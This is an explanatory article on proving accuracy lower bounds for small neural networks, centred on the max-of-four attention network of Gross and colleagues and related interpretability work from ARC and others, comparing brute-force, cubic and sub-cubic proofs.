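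We can prove some lower bounds on a network's accuracy without explaining how it works. Without running the network, we know its accuracy is at least 0%. If we run it on half the possible inputs and it gets them all right, its accuracy is at least 50%, and running it on every input gives the exact figure. An explanation is useful if it gives a higher bound for the same amount of computation.

### The largest of four numbers

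The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. The network has about 8,300 parameters and a single layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Gross and colleagues trained 151 versions from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs, or about 2% of the total. The trained networks averaged 99.92% accuracy on all possible inputs, so they can't have relied on stored answers.

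The attention head gives each of the four numbers an attention score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number goes up by 1, so a number gets about e^1.24, or 3.44, times the weight of a number one smaller. For the input (10, 12, 5, 11), the weights are 73% for 12, 21% for 11, 6% for 10 and almost nothing for 5. Copying a number raises its output score by about 22 points more than it raises the average output score of the others, so 12 gets the highest output score by a wide margin.

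The lead can be much smaller. For (11, 11, 12, 11), the 12 gets 53% of the weight and the three 11s share 47%, so 12 leads by only about 1.5 points. If the 12 had less than three times the weight of each 11, the network would answer 11.

The last number has two further effects. The head computes its scores from that position, and the number feeds directly into the output. Both are small in the trained networks, but a proof has to allow for them.

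### Checking every input

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs and certifies the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. (Counting only the matrix multiplications gives about 2¹⁶ operations per input, or 2⁴⁰ in total, which is still far more than the other proofs need.)

Every extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For lists of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took.

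### Inputs with at most three distinct numbers

A proof that needs much less computation checks only inputs that contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It relies on a theorem that if the network is right on certain simple inputs, it is also right on more complicated ones.

We can see why by ignoring the order of the numbers. Take the input (5, 9, 20, 7) and one particular wrong answer. Let T(n) be the attention weight on the number n, before the head scales the weights to add up to 1, multiplied by how far copying n favours the wrong answer over the right one. The right answer wins if the four values of T add up to less than zero. Their sum is

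T(5) + T(9) + T(20) + T(7) = ½[2T(5) + T(20) + T(7)] + ½[2T(9) + T(20) + T(7)]

The expressions in square brackets are the sums for the simpler inputs (5, 5, 20, 7) and (9, 9, 20, 7). If both are negative, so is their average. The largest and last numbers have to stay the same because T depends on both. The direct effect of the last number on the output doesn't break the argument, because we can include it in each T.

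This proof takes 2²⁵ operations and certifies an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call it the cubic proof because the number of combinations scales with 64³ instead of 64⁴. The bound is below the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong if any related simple input might fail, and assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

In *40* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Gross explains that the proof uses only one fact about the mechanism, which is that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The proof treats everything else as an error term. For longer lists, the same method certified 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, in under two minutes each.

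### Using the size of each number

The cubic proof still goes through every combination of three numbers. Gross and colleagues avoided this by using the fact that the attention score depends mainly on the size of the number the head attends to, and hardly at all on the last number. In a table of scores for every pair of numbers, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

A proof can therefore merge all numbers well below the largest. If the largest is 40, it might treat everything up to 35 as one case and assume that copying any of these numbers does as much harm as copying the worst of them. It also finds the worst effect of each part of the network separately. For instance, it calculates the most harm the last number can do through its direct path to the output, and uses that figure for every possible largest number.

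These separate worst cases may never occur together. Suppose the right answer's lead is f + g. For one value of the largest number, f is 0 and g is between 9 and 11. For another, f is 10 and g is between −1 and 1. The lead is always at least 9, but adding the lowest f to the lowest g gives 0 − 1 = −1, so the proof fails. Gross and colleagues fixed this by moving the average of g for each largest number into f. Then f is 10 in both cases, g varies only between −1 and 1, and the bound is 10 − 1 = 9.

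This trick raises the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. With it, the proof takes about 2²¹ operations, a sixteenth as many as the cubic proof takes.

### Small errors at their worst

The remaining loss comes mostly from parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Researchers usually test such parts by replacing them with zeros or averages. When Gross and colleagues deleted the effect of position on attention, accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. But a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take the worst possible values, unless it can rule those values out.

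This assumption greatly overstates the error when errors pass through several steps. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Once the main pattern is removed, what remains in each matrix looks like small random numbers. Each multiplication adds up 32 products, which mostly cancel because their signs differ. If each product has size 1, a typical sum is about √32, or 5.7, but the worst possible sum is 32. Over three multiplications, the worst case grows to about 180 times the typical one. Scores with errors that large are useless, since an error of 0.14 is enough to change the answer for (11, 11, 12, 11).

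Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors cancel, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that computation. Using the least compute-intensive method to bound the attention errors reduced the certified accuracy to 31.6%. In larger networks, non-linear steps between the matrices make it much harder to check how errors combine.

Across Gross and colleagues' 102 proof strategies, those that used more of the explanation tended to give weaker bounds. Their proofs were also shorter, so the weaker bounds don't mean that understanding is unhelpful. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were higher for networks whose attention scores fitted the main pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the height of the bound as a measure of an explanation's accuracy, and the length of the proof as a measure of its simplicity. A bound of 70% is far higher than checking inputs individually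 could prove with 2²¹ operations, which would cover at most about 32 of the 16.8 million inputs.

### How the proofs match the three accounts

The proofs correspond roughly to the three accounts of features, although this is an interpretation that Gross and colleagues don't make themselves:

| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input separately | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | Memorised inputs |
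| At most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | Classes of inputs |
| Attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% | Intermediate variable |

The proofs match the descriptions only loosely. The brute-force proof works for any network, so it doesn't imply that this one memorised anything. The cubic proof doesn't strictly partition the inputs, because each input can depend on several simple ones. The sub-cubic proof only partly uses size as a variable, since it still treats each possible largest number as a separate case. The network starts with an unrelated vector for each number, so a result for 40 doesn't necessarily hold for 41. Gross also notes that none of the proofs uses the fact that the network encodes size roughly linearly.

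The table therefore shows how many inputs each description can cover and with how much work, rather than which account is best. A description in terms of variables can cover the most inputs with the least work, but only to the extent that the network follows that description closely.

### When one test can stand for many

Testing one input from each class is enough only if a proof shows that the network treats the rest of the class similarly. Suppose the right answer scores 5 points above the next-best answer on the tested input. If this lead varies by at most 3 points within the class, the network is right on the whole class, but if it could vary by 6, the network might be wrong on another input. The cubic proof instead checks extreme inputs rather than typical ones, and uses a theorem that if the network is right on these, it is right on the rest.

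*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) gives an example where classes alone were not enough to prove a useful bound. The networks learned to combine two operations into one. For instance, given two reorderings of five objects, a network finds the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. According to one explanation, each neuron gives the same output for every operation in certain classes, so a proof should need to check only one member of each class. But the explanation didn't specify other details of the neurons, and assuming the worst case for those details made the bounds worthless.

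A different explanation, based on the symmetries of the operations, gave useful bounds for most of the trained networks. These symmetries mean that running an idealised network on one input establishes its accuracy on all inputs. The proof then counts the inputs on which the idealised network's lead exceeds the greatest possible difference between it and the real network.

Estimating average accuracy takes less computation with random testing than with a proof. For the largest-of-four networks, 10,000 random inputs would usually give an estimate within about 0.06 percentage points of the true accuracy. But these networks copy the numbers from 0 to about 6 unreliably, and only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers, so a random test of 10,000 would include one or two of them. Case-by-case proofs give a separate bound for each group of inputs, so a researcher can give more weight to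 the inputs that matter most.

### Does this work beyond tiny networks?

One objection is that the network is tiny and its task is trivial. It also has no MLP, and Gross considers non-linear layers the hardest part of a network to compress. Gross and colleagues reply that proofs measure how well researchers understand a network, so if the proofs don't scale, that may be because the explanations don't. Gross told Filan that one part of the method, the techniques for bounding small errors, worked unchanged on group operations and modular addition. Gross also said that the same line of research led to the explanation of the middle layer in modular addition as an area under a curve.

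But even smaller networks can be hard to explain in this way. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a ReLU network with 10 parameters, ARC checked the linear regions of the input space one by one and correctly predicted an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, however, and the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

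Finding some of a network's intermediate variables is not enough to predict how often it will be right. In a network with 432 parameters that handles lists of ten numbers, ARC's researchers found intermediate variables, including a neuron that holds approximately the largest number seen so far, excluding the most recent one. But they have not yet been able to use these variables to estimate the network's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does, partly because most of the other neurons were densely connected and the errors in the researchers' approximations grew.

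*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the approach to small language models, including one with 33 million parameters that generates children's stories. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs the activations of several layers from a single set of latents. If the latents never interacted, a proof could follow each one through the model once, without running the model on every text. Because they do interact, the proof relies on the strongest latent at each neuron and treats the others as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest latent accounted for only 30% of the total size of the latents' contributions to a neuron. The resulting bounds were informative for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. A training penalty on the other latents raised the strongest latent's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

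Other recent work proves more limited claims. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, found circuits in image models that provably agree with the full model for all small changes to chosen images. The proof doesn't cover images that are very different from those. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated guaranteed limits on how far SAEs and transcoders can differ from the layers they describe, and found larger differences in later layers.

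Another option, suggested by Gross, is to prove what researchers understand and estimate whatever looks random, giving up guarantees for the unexplained parts. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from ARC, shows that such estimates can work without running the network on any inputs and with less computation than sampling. So far this applies to wide networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. Such an estimate also can't rule out a rare input on which the small errors are all in the same direction.
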